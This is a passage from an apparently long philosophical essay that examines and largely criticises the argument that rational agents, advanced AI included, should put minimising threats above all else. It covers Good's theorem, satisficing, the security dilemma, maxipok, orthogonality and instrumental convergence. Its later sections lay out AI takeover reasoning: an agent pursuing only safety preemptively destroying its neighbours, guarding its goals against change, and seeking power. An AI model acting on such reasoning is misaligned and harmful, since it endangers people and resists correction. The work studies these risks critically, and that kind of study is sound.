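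Larger stakes do not always make inquiry more valuable. If the loss is a billion units instead of 1,000, the agent should buy the countermeasure straight away. A perfect test would be worth only 49.5 units, because it could only save the agent the price of the countermeasure.

The black hole reappears if nobody knows of a countermeasure. Suppose a research project has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a countermeasure that costs 50 units. If the danger carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a billion units, the project is worth almost 10,000 units, and its value grows without limit as the possible loss grows. Munthe's challenge is therefore most serious for dangers that people can describe but do not know how to prevent.

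### Good's theorem

The same method works for any decision in which the agent can list the possibilities and give them credences. Let V(p) be the highest expected utility the agent can get from any of its options when its credences are p. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information in a way that amounts to

average of V(credences after the information) − V(credences now).

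In the example, V is now −10. A perfect test gives an average of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−50) = −0.5, which is again 9.5 higher than V.

I. J. Good, who also published the Good–Turing estimate, proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. His proof compares an agent that decides now with one that waits for a result e:

deciding now = max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

deciding later = Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e)

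Here EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a given the result e. An agent that decides now must take the same action whatever the result would be. One that waits for the result can choose a different action for each result, or take the action it would have taken anyway, so it cannot expect to do worse. Frank Ramsey anticipated the theorem in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to another early version, which Hosiasson published in 1931.

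This result applies only to free information, so it does not justify endless searching. Searching takes time at the very least, and in the example, an agent that gives up more than 9.5 units to run the test is worse off than one that ignores the threat.

Even free information can do harm when the theorem's assumptions fail. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false". London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several assumptions, including that the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world is true. It also cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it. Suppose a group of homeowners want to insure one another against fire. If a perfect forecast tells everyone which house will burn down, nobody will insure its owner. Before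 hearing the forecast, they would all have preferred not to have it.

### Threats that nobody has conceived

To calculate that the test was worth 9.5 units, the agent needed a credence in the threat, the size of the loss, the price of a countermeasure and a list of possible test results. It has none of these for a threat that nobody has conceived. It can't design a test either, because it doesn't know what would count as finding the threat. If it guessed the missing numbers, its answer would depend on the guesses. Even if only the credence were unknown, and could lie anywhere between 0 and 5 per cent, a perfect test could be worth anything from nothing to 47.5 units.

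London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by pausing to think more carefully about its options and values. They include a catch-all for options the agent has not thought of. But the agent still needs probabilities for what its reflection might reveal, and their formula for the gain leaves out what the agent loses by pausing.

*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can also have negative value for an agent that is unaware of some possibilities, even if the agent has correct credences about everything it is aware of. This is because the agent misinterprets what changes in its own awareness reveal. For example, a woman may draw a conclusion when somebody warns her of a danger she had never heard of, but draw none when nobody warns her, because she doesn't know that a warning was possible.

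Munthe calls value-of-information methods "mostly normatively inert or arbitrary". They can show that some knowledge gaps do not matter because closing them would not change the decision, but he thinks they leave most gaps unresolved. In *The Price of Precaution*, a set of lecture slides, he adds that asking whether new evidence would change the decision presupposes a standard for good decisions. The same standard has to determine how much to spend on getting the evidence.

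This complaint is too harsh for cases like the worked example, where the agent's goal provides the standard and the method gives a definite limit. It is fair for threats that nobody has conceived of, but it does not help the threat-priority argument, because an agent that cannot calculate the value of a search has not shown that the search is worth giving up everything else.

An agent can sometimes estimate the value of a search from the results of past searches, just as the builder used past renovations to budget for surprises. A falling Good–Turing estimate would suggest that new discoveries are becoming rarer.

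### A good enough option

Munthe's theoretical way out of the black hole relies on the idea of a good enough option. Suppose engineers can use a new technology immediately, never use it, or study it first for up to eight years. If five years of study is good enough given what is at stake, stopping earlier would be irresponsible, and the losses from studying longer would be too great to justify. After five years, they should decide based on what they know, even though they could learn more.

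Munthe rejects the view that an option is good enough if it is a reasonable compromise among those available. If everyone already lives to 300, and a risky treatment might extend life to 400 or 500, every option is more than good enough, and hardly any extra risk is worth taking. If the options are lives of 30, 40 or 50 years, none is good enough, including the middle one. An ultimate harm also distorts any compromise, because its weight makes spending everything to prevent it look like the only acceptable option.

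He therefore prefers an absolute standard, which does not depend on the alternatives. Once an option meets it, further precaution becomes far harder to justify, however great the possible harm. People would not have to give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to prepare an escape to other stars in case a meteorite strikes.

Munthe concedes that he has not worked out what makes an option good enough, and that the attempt may fail. Until someone works this out, the absolute standard mostly restates the conclusion he wants. A fanatic would answer that even clean water is worth giving up for a chance to save everything, and the standard gives her no reason to change her mind.

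### Fixing the exit in advance

Munthe's practical solution addresses two human weaknesses. People are reluctant to begin large projects with no definite end, but once they begin, they keep finding reasons to continue. Without limits, they are likely to ignore ultimate harms altogether and devote too many resources to lesser dangers. Munthe proposes that they decide before they start when the work will end and what would make them abandon it.

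For example, in 1998 NASA set itself ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre across. It reached the target about three years late, and by then Congress had set a new one for asteroids more than 140 metres across. The search continued only because people had separately decided that smaller asteroids were worth finding.

Munthe leaves open where the exit points should be. He considers this a smaller problem than defining "good enough", because a practical limit can be somewhat arbitrary as long as it works reasonably well. He compares such a limit to password rules, which must be strict enough to keep intruders out but not so strict that people write their passwords down. He finds the practical solution slightly more promising than the theoretical one.

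It is good advice for governments, but it does not refute the threat-priority argument. That argument is about every rational agent, and a machine might have neither weakness.

### Deciding how long to search

Thinking takes time for machines too, which gives them another reason to accept limits they cannot fully justify. An agent could calculate how long to search before it starts. But that calculation also takes time, so the agent could first calculate how long to spend on it, and so on. If it had to settle each of these questions first, it would never start searching.

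In the 1950s the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed a way to avoid this regress, which he called satisficing. An agent that satisfices sets a level that counts as good enough and takes the first option that reaches it. In 1958 James March and Simon compared this to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than for the sharpest needle in it. A warehouse manager who satisfices might stop inspecting after three inspections in a row find nothing serious.

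If the agent had to calculate the right level, the regress would restart. Simon's answer was that it can start with a level based on experience, then raise it if good options are easy to find and lower it if they are not. Some economists reply that satisficing is only maximising with the cost of searching included. But to maximise in this way, an agent needs to know how likely it is to find something better, and it does not know this for threats it has not conceived of. Satisficing requires less information, though an agent that sets the level badly might stop just before discovering a serious hazard.

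Chess programs can do better because they can estimate what they may have missed. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* gives the example of a beginner who captures a pawn without noticing that the move is a blunder. Someone who has overlooked one such fact may well have overlooked others. Chess engines estimate this danger to decide when to stop analysing and play the best move found so far. Programmers can check the estimates against millions of games, and fixed rules determine every possible position, but nobody has a comparable record for threats that no one has thought of.

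### Searches that create threats

Searching can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Janet Parker caught smallpox and died in 1978, a year after the last natural case. She worked in a Birmingham building where scientists studied the virus. Munthe warns that halting a technology while people investigate its dangers may be risky, because they might need it to prevent a different disaster.

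In the worked example, the perfect test was worth 9.5 units. If running it had a 0.95 per cent chance of causing a 1,000-unit loss, that risk would cancel the whole benefit, and the agent should refuse the test even if it were free.

Research to prevent an ultimate harm can also risk causing it, and that risk can limit how much research is worth doing, however bad the harm is. Suppose scientists study viruses to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. Their first year of work lowers the chance of such a pandemic by 16 in a million, and each further year lowers it by half as much as the year before. But every year of work adds a 3 in a million chance that an accident will start one. The third year lowers the chance by 4 in a million, which is more than the accident risk, but the fourth would lower it by only 2 in a million. The scientists should stop after three years, even if they care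 only about preventing the pandemic.

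## Is minimising threats a coherent goal, and a stable one?

Scientists try to prevent pandemics because they care about the people who would die in one. Every reason considered so far for reducing a threat has come from some other goal, and that goal has also limited how much protection was worthwhile. A defender of the threat-priority argument could remove this limit by supposing that threat minimisation is an agent's final goal, meaning that the agent wants it for its own sake and counts no level of safety as enough.

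### A goal that satisfies the axioms

Suppose a museum guard cares only about whether a certain painting survives until the end of the year. She ranks her options by r, the probability of losing it. If survival has a utility of 1 and loss a utility of 0, the expected utility of an option is

(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0 = 1 − r.

Choosing the lowest r is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, and her preferences meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Because r is always a number, she can compare any two options and her preferences cannot run in a circle. If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option, since the coin toss halves the difference in risk without reversing it.

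The remaining condition, continuity, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent under A, 5 per cent under B and 20 per cent under C. A gamble that gives her A with a probability of 15/19, and C otherwise, also carries a 5 per cent risk, so it is as good for her as B and the condition holds.

Nobody can exploit this guard with a money pump. She would close the museum forever to cut the risk from one in a million to one in two million, which is extreme but consistent.

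### Threats to what?

The guard's goal is coherent because it specifies a painting and a date. An instruction to minimise threats specifies neither, even though something is a threat only in relation to a goal. Baldwin (1997) notes in *The concept of security* that proposals to widen the idea of security usually rest on arguments about which values people should protect, and whose. *The Meaning of ‘Security’* lists things that states try to secure, including wetlands, endangered species, heritage languages and the rule of law. Protecting one thing can endanger another, as when draining a marsh removes a malaria threat to villagers but kills the frogs.

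Naming the thing to protect may not be enough. A baker's output, unlike a painting's survival, comes in degrees, so she must also decide what counts as a loss. If she measures a threat by how far it would be expected to push her output below a perfect day's 200 loaves, minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising expected loaves, which is an ordinary baker's goal. If she instead counts only days with fewer than 50 loaves as losses, she will choose a certain 50 loaves over a near-certain 200 with the slightest chance of 49.

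An agent that protects several things also needs to know how much each one matters. Suppose the museum has a manuscript as well as the painting. Sprinklers would cut the risk of losing the painting from 3 to 1 per cent, but the water would raise the risk to the manuscript from 1 to 4 per cent. The guard should want sprinklers only if losing the painting is more than one and a half times as bad as losing the manuscript. The goal of minimising threats does not specify how bad one loss is compared with the other. Counting the threats won't help, because she could list fire as one threat or arson, lightning and faulty wiring as three.

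Governments face the same question when they weigh security against everything else. Baldwin distinguishes three answers. The prime value approach puts security first because people can enjoy little else without it. The same is true of food, yet people stop buying food when they have enough. The core value approach treats security as one of a few especially important values, but a government must still choose among them. Only the marginal value approach gives an agent a reason to stop seeking more security, because it makes the value of extra security depend on how much the agent already has and what it would give up for more.

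### An order form with no best number

A coherent ranking may still have no best option. Suppose the guard can order as many locks as she likes, and each lock halves the risk to the painting. With n locks, the risk is

r / 2^n

where r is the risk without any. Whatever number she writes on the order form, a larger one would have been better. If she keeps adding digits and never sends the form, she gets no locks at all, which is the worst result.

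A limited budget solves this problem, but most people would not welcome the solution. If the guard can afford 40 locks, the best number is 40, and she should spend everything she has. The agent in the earlier model of a protection budget stopped sooner because it wanted to produce something with the rest of its resources, but the guard has no such reason to stop. She could settle for a number that is good enough, as Herbert Simon advised, but then she would no longer be minimising the risk.

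### Putting threats strictly first

A defender might let the agent keep its original goal but rank it below minimising threats. A baker with this ranking would always choose the option with the lowest risk of losing her bakery, and would consider how many loaves she could bake only when two options carried the same risk. She would have the kind of lexical preferences that Bartha and DesRoches proposed for catastrophes.

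As with the town's dams, exact ties almost never occur, because even lighting the oven might start a fire and opening the door might let in a burglar. So she never bakes, and someone watching her could not tell whether she cared about loaves, cakes or nothing.

Her preferences also break continuity, which the museum guard's did not. Consider three options:

| | Risk of losing the bakery | Loaves |
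|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 200 |
| B | 1% | 100 |
| C | 2% | 200 |

She prefers A to B and B to C. But any gamble between A and C, even one that gives her A with a probability of 0.999999, carries a risk above 1 per cent, so she prefers B to it. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so no single utility number can represent what she wants.

As with the dams, this does not make her preferences inconsistent. What she has lost is any practical connection between her two goals.

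She might try to restore it by treating small differences in risk as ties. Suppose she ignores differences of less than 0.1 percentage points and faces another three options:

| | Risk of losing the bakery | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00% | 100 |
| E | 1.08% | 150 |
| F | 1.16% | 200 |

She now prefers E to D and F to E, because the risks are close enough and she gets more loaves. But she prefers D to F, because those risks differ by 0.16 points. Her preferences are circular, so a trader could charge her for each swap. She could avoid this by sorting risks into fixed bands, such as 1.0 to 1.1 per cent and 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. But then the difference between 1.0999 and 1.1001 per cent would outweigh any number of loaves, while she would ignore larger differences within a band.

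### Cheap ways to succeed

An agent might also minimise threats in ways that nobody intended. If the museum guard wants as few threats to the painting as possible, she can burn it, since nobody can steal or damage a painting that no longer exists. Minimising threats to the painting allows this, although her original goal rules it out because burning the painting makes its loss certain.

If she tries to keep her list of known threats short, she can switch off the smoke alarm and stop reading the police reports. This also fails under the original goal, because she can see in advance that a fire is more likely to destroy the painting if the alarm is off, even though she will hear less about fires. The goal has to concern what happens to the painting rather than what she will later believe about it.

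A third trick, protecting something by never using it, is harder to exclude. Engineers can keep a space probe safe from almost everything by leaving it in a warehouse, and the guard can seal the painting in a vault where nobody will ever see it. To object, we have to say what the probe and the painting are for. Once the goal includes a successful mission, leaving the probe in the warehouse guarantees failure. The engineers should then launch it and accept the dangers of space, as they would have done if they had never considered minimising threats.

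### Surviving forever

The guard's goal had an end date, but an agent that puts survival first may want to survive indefinitely. A constant yearly risk then makes eventual ruin certain, as Taleb and his co-authors emphasised. Even a risk that falls towards zero makes ruin certain if it falls too slowly.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks of destruction in each year, given survival until then, and suppose none of them equals 1. The chance of surviving forever is the infinite product

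P = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

and P is above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. The reason is that 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), so P is never greater than e raised to minus the sum. If the sum is infinite, P is zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than 1. The chance of destruction after that year cannot exceed their total, so the agent has some chance of escaping it forever.

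Suppose the yearly risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but the chance of surviving n years is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which also shrinks towards zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of surviving forever.

One way to reduce risk over time is to make copies. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) imagines someone who keeps data on hard drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. She has one drive in the first year, two in the second, and so on, and replaces any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever.

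Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that much slower growth is enough. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and the agent starts with one copy and adds another in year 5, year 25, year 125 and so on. It needs only nine copies after a million years, and its chance of surviving forever is about 44 per cent. Trying to stay safe forever therefore need not take all of an agent's resources.

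Even here, an agent may have no best plan. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that there is no slowest schedule for adding copies that still gives the agent a chance of surviving forever. It can always wait one more year before adding the next copy, which lowers that chance but leaves it above zero. An agent that wants to spend as little as possible on survival while keeping some chance of it therefore has the museum guard's problem in reverse.

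These results assume that nothing destroys all the copies at once. If a comet or an error in the copying system has a constant chance each year of destroying them all, P is zero however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common risks to dominate in practice, and add that the universe may eventually be unable to store information.

Risks common to every option are a particular problem for the threat-priority argument. Suppose an agent assigns a constant, nonzero yearly chance to unknown threats destroying everything, whatever it does. Every option then has zero chance of leading to endless survival. If the agent puts endless survival strictly first, all its options tie and its second goal settles every choice. The baker who never baked would now bake all day and ignore the risk of fire. To avoid this, the agent has to aim for a long expected life instead, which brings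 back the trade-off between risk and output.

### When safety alarms the neighbours

In the cases so far, nobody reacts to the agent's precautions. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examines what happens when somebody does. Unlike a householder who puts bars on her windows, a state that arms itself for defence often makes others less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade.

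The things an agent wants to protect can also multiply. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further away from India.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that fear can lead to an attack that nobody wants. In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

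One version of Schelling's game has the following pay-offs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player holds back | Second player attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| First player attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Let p be the first player's credence that the second will attack. Then

EU(hold back) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5p

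EU(attack) = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5p

and the first player should hold back only if p is below 50 per cent. More generally, if a successful surprise is worth h and being its victim is worth −h, p has to be below 1 − h.

Schelling expected small fears to feed on each other and grow, but found that in this game they do not. Suppose each player has a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. If both chances are below a certain limit, both players hold back, and fear does not make an attack more likely. If one player's chance is above the limit, both attack, because the other player strikes first in self-defense and the riskier player, expecting this, strikes too.

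Threat minimisation changes the pay-offs. An ordinary state values trade and the lives of its soldiers, so it prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. An agent that cares only about safety may not, because peace leaves its neighbour able to attack later, while a successful attack might end the danger for good. In that case h is above 1, and the agent does better by attacking whatever the neighbour does. A neighbour who understands this has nothing to gain from restraint, so both attack and get 0. The agent has then brought on the attack it wanted to prevent, from a neighbour who would have been happy to live in peace.

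Looking for threats can be dangerous too. Schelling considers warning systems that sometimes mistake a seagull for a bomber. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to raise a false alarm, which may start a war. Each side's vigilance makes the other less safe, so the other becomes more vigilant. In a symmetrical version of his model, both sides would do best to have no warning system if they had to use identical systems and a surprise attack was not too tempting.

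An agent that understands the dilemma may be able to reduce it. Schelling compares two rivals to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Jervis reports that some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Russians made their missiles harder to destroy. A threat minimiser could accept this advice if it cared about the overall probability of loss and judged that a safer rival was less likely to attack, but not if it had to remove every threat it found, because a rival with protected missiles is still a threat.

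Jervis argues that the dilemma is less severe when defence is easier than attack and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that can survive a first blow can also wait before acting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, surrounded by sea, took a relaxed view of disturbances in Europe, while Austria, which had strong neighbours, claimed a right to interfere in their affairs. Too little suspicion can also be disastrous. Jervis thinks the British helped to destroy Europe in the 1930s by treating Hitler as someone with limited and legitimate grievances.

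The argument from retaliation does not apply to an agent too strong to fear retaliation. Its neighbours may arm themselves in alarm, but this does not endanger it. If it cares only about its own safety, it has no reason to spare them, and a small chance that they will become dangerous later is a reason to destroy them now. Threat minimisation may then be a stable goal for the agent while being catastrophic for everyone else.

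An agent that accepts the threat-priority argument could never be certain that it was this strong. If it cannot rule out unknown threats, it cannot rule out that its victims could retaliate in some unknown way. This doubt might make the agent hesitate, but it protects the victims poorly, because the agent may still judge that leaving them alone is riskier.

### Three ways to repair the goal

The simplest fix is a threshold. The agent reduces the risk of losing what it protects to, say, 1 per cent, and then turns to its other goals. This gives it a stopping point, though a somewhat arbitrary one. An agent that insists on the threshold will give up any number of loaves to cut the risk from 1.01 to 0.99 per cent, but none to cut it from 0.99 to 0.01. If unknown threats keep the risk at 2 per cent whatever it does, it will never reach the threshold and will keep giving up loaves indefinitely.

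The threshold also has to cover the agent's whole future rather than each year separately. The agent could allow a risk of 0.5 per cent in the first century, 0.25 per cent in the second and so on, halving it each time. The total would then never exceed 1 per cent, provided the agent can keep reducing the risk.

A budget avoids the problem of an unreachable target. The agent could spend 5 per cent of its resources on making threats less likely and the rest on its original goal, so that goal would always get something. But 5 per cent may be far too much in a year with few threats, and it would be far too little if astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth. A fixed budget makes most sense for an agent that cannot estimate what protection would achieve. Such an agent still has to decide which threats to spend the budget on, so it needs to know how much the things it protects matter.

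Bostrom's maxipok principle fixes a different problem with the goal by specifying what to protect, which is humanity's long-term potential as well as its survival. Under it, people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Locking everyone in a bunker forever would count as a catastrophe even if everyone survived. Like the museum guard's goal, maxipok is formally coherent because it divides all outcomes into two classes.

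That division is the main target of *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Suppose terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100 units, the expected values are

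without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with the world government: 1 × 95 = 95.

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, although it is the worse option. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

The longer paper separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks the action and b the baseline in which nobody takes it. The action's overall impact is

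(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first part comes from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5, so the overall impact is −4.

The objection depends on the numbers. If the government cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent and still made the future 5 per cent worse, expected value would rise from 80 to 85.5, and maxipok would give the right answer. The objection also requires the loss to last, because if later generations could restore their freedom after a century, the loss would affect only a tiny part of a long future.

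Bostrom's more general defence is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad. If any reasonably good civilisation would gradually approach the best possible one, people could safely ignore differences among the good futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes this idea seriously but rejects it. One of its examples is an immortal dictator who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. The future could then have almost any value, depending on what he happened to want. This is a strong reason to treat maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom presented it.

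Maxipok also fails to supply the missing optimum. Someone who applied it strictly would always prefer a 99.9999 per cent chance of an OK outcome to a 99.999 per cent chance, whatever else they had to give up. Maxipok is the only one of the three repairs that specifies what to protect, but unlike the threshold and the budget, it gives an agent no point at which to stop.

### Would the agent keep its goal?

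An agent normally judges a change of goal by the goals it has now. The museum guard would refuse a pill that made her care about sculpture instead, because she would then take worse care of the painting. In this sense threat minimisation is stable, but so are most goals, including a man's wish to do nothing but check locks. A goal's stability therefore does not show that other agents have a reason to adopt it.

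The baker who wants loaves would refuse a pill that made her care only about threats, because she can foresee that she would stop baking. If she began taking precautions for the sake of her bread and then noticed that they had replaced her baking, she would have good reason to cut back. A baker who already puts minimising threats strictly first would not have that reason. Her wish for loaves matters only when her options are equally good at minimising threats, and this applies to whether she keeps her priorities as much as to whether she bakes.

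A threat minimiser might still decide to change its goal in order to be safer. If its neighbours would attack any agent with its goal and could see what its goal was, it would be safer if it came to value peace and stopped regarding every rival as a danger. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it tells people to believe some other theory instead, and threat minimisation could be self-effacing in the same way. This depends on whether others can check that the change is real, since an agent that only pretends to have changed is as dangerous as before.

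An agent also takes a risk by changing itself. Eubanks argues that a single agent without copies can survive indefinitely only by continually getting better at predicting its surroundings. But he warns that this strategy runs into problems when the agent can modify itself, and he illustrates them with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). An agent that rewrites itself may be unable to prove that the new version will keep working, while one that never changes may meet a danger it is not clever enough to foresee. The agent cannot remove both threats, so it has to choose which to accept.

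## Would an advanced AI come to minimise threats whatever its goal?

An agent that already puts threats first may have good reason to go on doing so, but that gives an agent with a different goal no reason to start. Forum writers who defend the threat-priority argument still expect an advanced AI to put threats first, because they think a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what it ought to do and drop whatever goal its makers had given it. This view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

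Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI, explains the idea with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would also remember to eat and do research, because both would help them make more. If people can reason this way for pay, a machine could do the same with paperclips as its ultimate goal.

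The weak form of the thesis is only that such a machine is possible. In the strong form, the machine also needs no blind spot or extra complexity to keep it wanting paperclips, so it can be as capable as a machine with a nobler goal. Both forms exclude goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. Neither implies that engineers are equally likely to build every kind of machine. The weak form is hard to deny, but the strong form is more open to doubt because some goals might be hard to keep for a machine that can think about them and rewrite itself.

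### A norm that nobody has discovered

The Futurium author's suggestion that undiscovered objective norms may exist can be turned into an argument against the thesis:

1. There may be something that every agent ought to do, whatever it wants, and no agent can rule this out.
2. An agent that may have such a goal without knowing what it is should prepare for any goal.
3. Power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, helps with any goal.
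4. So every rational agent should seek power, and guard it against threats, before doing anything else.

Defenders sometimes support the opening step with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that certain mathematical systems contain true statements they cannot prove. This does not show that a universal norm might be one of those truths. But the step does not need the theorems, because philosophers still disagree about whether objective norms exist, and a careful agent may well give such norms some credence as a result.

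The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which norms exist. If there were an objective norm against filling the world with paperclips, a machine that did so would be acting wrongly, but engineers could still build it and its calculations would still work. Arbital presents the thesis as a claim about computer science that leaves open whether some moralities are better justified than others. The thesis conflicts only with the view that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it.

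Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligent machine, one far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, would also be better at ethics, and would see that it should not kill everyone to achieve a trivial goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it might see this and not care. A machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go could work out that killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments, but it would still carry on.

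Häggström argues that an objective norm would change the machine's behaviour only if three controversial views were all true. The first, moral realism, is that there is an objectively true morality. The second, moral cognitivism in the sense he needs, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what that morality is. The third, moral internalism, is that any such agent who knows it will act on it. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. He also admits that part of his case is circular. When a critic suggested that a paperclip maximiser might switch to a worthier goal, he replied that its final goal would then never have been paperclips. In replying this way, he assumed that machines can have fixed final goals.

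Even if Häggström's three conditions hold, they give the threat-priority argument little support. Internalism, as he describes it, is about agents who know what is right, while the machine in the argument only suspects that there is something to know. If it did discover the true morality, it would do whatever that morality required, which might have little to do with threats. Häggström discusses a possibility raised by Bostrom, that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that obeyed such a morality might turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. It would guard against threats only as a means to more pleasure.

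Suppose, though, that a machine already wants to obey the unknown norm. It cannot rule out a norm that requires every agent to seek power, but it cannot rule out one that forbids this, or one that tells agents to use as few resources as possible. This is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager in another form. A defender may answer that power would help with most norms and break only a few. But the machine also has to consider how bad it would be to break those few. If seeking power gains one unit under norms that the machine gives a total credence of 90 per cent, and loses ten units under the rest, its expected value is

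0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

and the machine should not do it. For norms that nobody has discovered, the machine has no good way to find these numbers.

### Self-protection as a means

It is much easier to argue that a machine would protect itself for the sake of the goal it already has. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. They expect that machines with a wide range of goals would also find it useful to keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. How long a machine needs to stay in operation depends on its goal. Stuart Russell's robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, but as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes, a system with a broad goal may need to survive much longer.

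Thorstad points out that people often pass from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that agents will pursue it, and from there to the claim that they will pursue it at terrible cost to others. The threat-priority argument needs a further claim about priority. Similar claims about money show how different these are:

| Claim about self-protection | Similar claim about money |
|---|---|
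| It would help with most goals | Most people could use more money |
| Most intelligent agents will pursue it | Most people will work for pay |
| They will pursue it even if this means disempowering humanity | Most people would take over the world to get rich |
| They will put it before everything else, without end | Most people would save every penny and never buy anything |

Thorstad attributes the gaps to agents having more than one goal. He could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals, because they may give at least some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

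This is a good reason not to expect catastrophe from every AI that finds power useful. It is less reassuring about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, since it has no competing values to hold it back. But even that machine has a reason not to put protection first, because it cannot turn the resources it uses to guard its factory into paperclips.

The thesis also needs a clear account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Another is based on how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports the dangerous form of convergence. On the first account, whether an action promotes a goal also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Hiring a guard may make a baker's success more likely than doing nothing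 would, but less likely than spending the same money on flour.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. They think an agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it. They may be right about what rationality forbids, but their argument does not show that an agent would choose to abandon its goal. Like the museum guard offered the pill, the agent makes that choice while it still has the goal.

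Even so, an agent that keeps its goal only because doing so helps achieve it will change that goal if the change would achieve enough more. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders a paperclip maximiser to start preserving ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of a mountain. Obeying would result in more paperclips, so the maximiser changes its goal.

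### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known formal support for instrumental convergence comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows a policy that earns it as much reward as possible. The power of a state is roughly the reward that an agent starting there could earn, averaged over many possible reward functions. The exact definition is

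power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V(s) is the largest total reward, weighted this way, that the agent can get from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the definition leaves out because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

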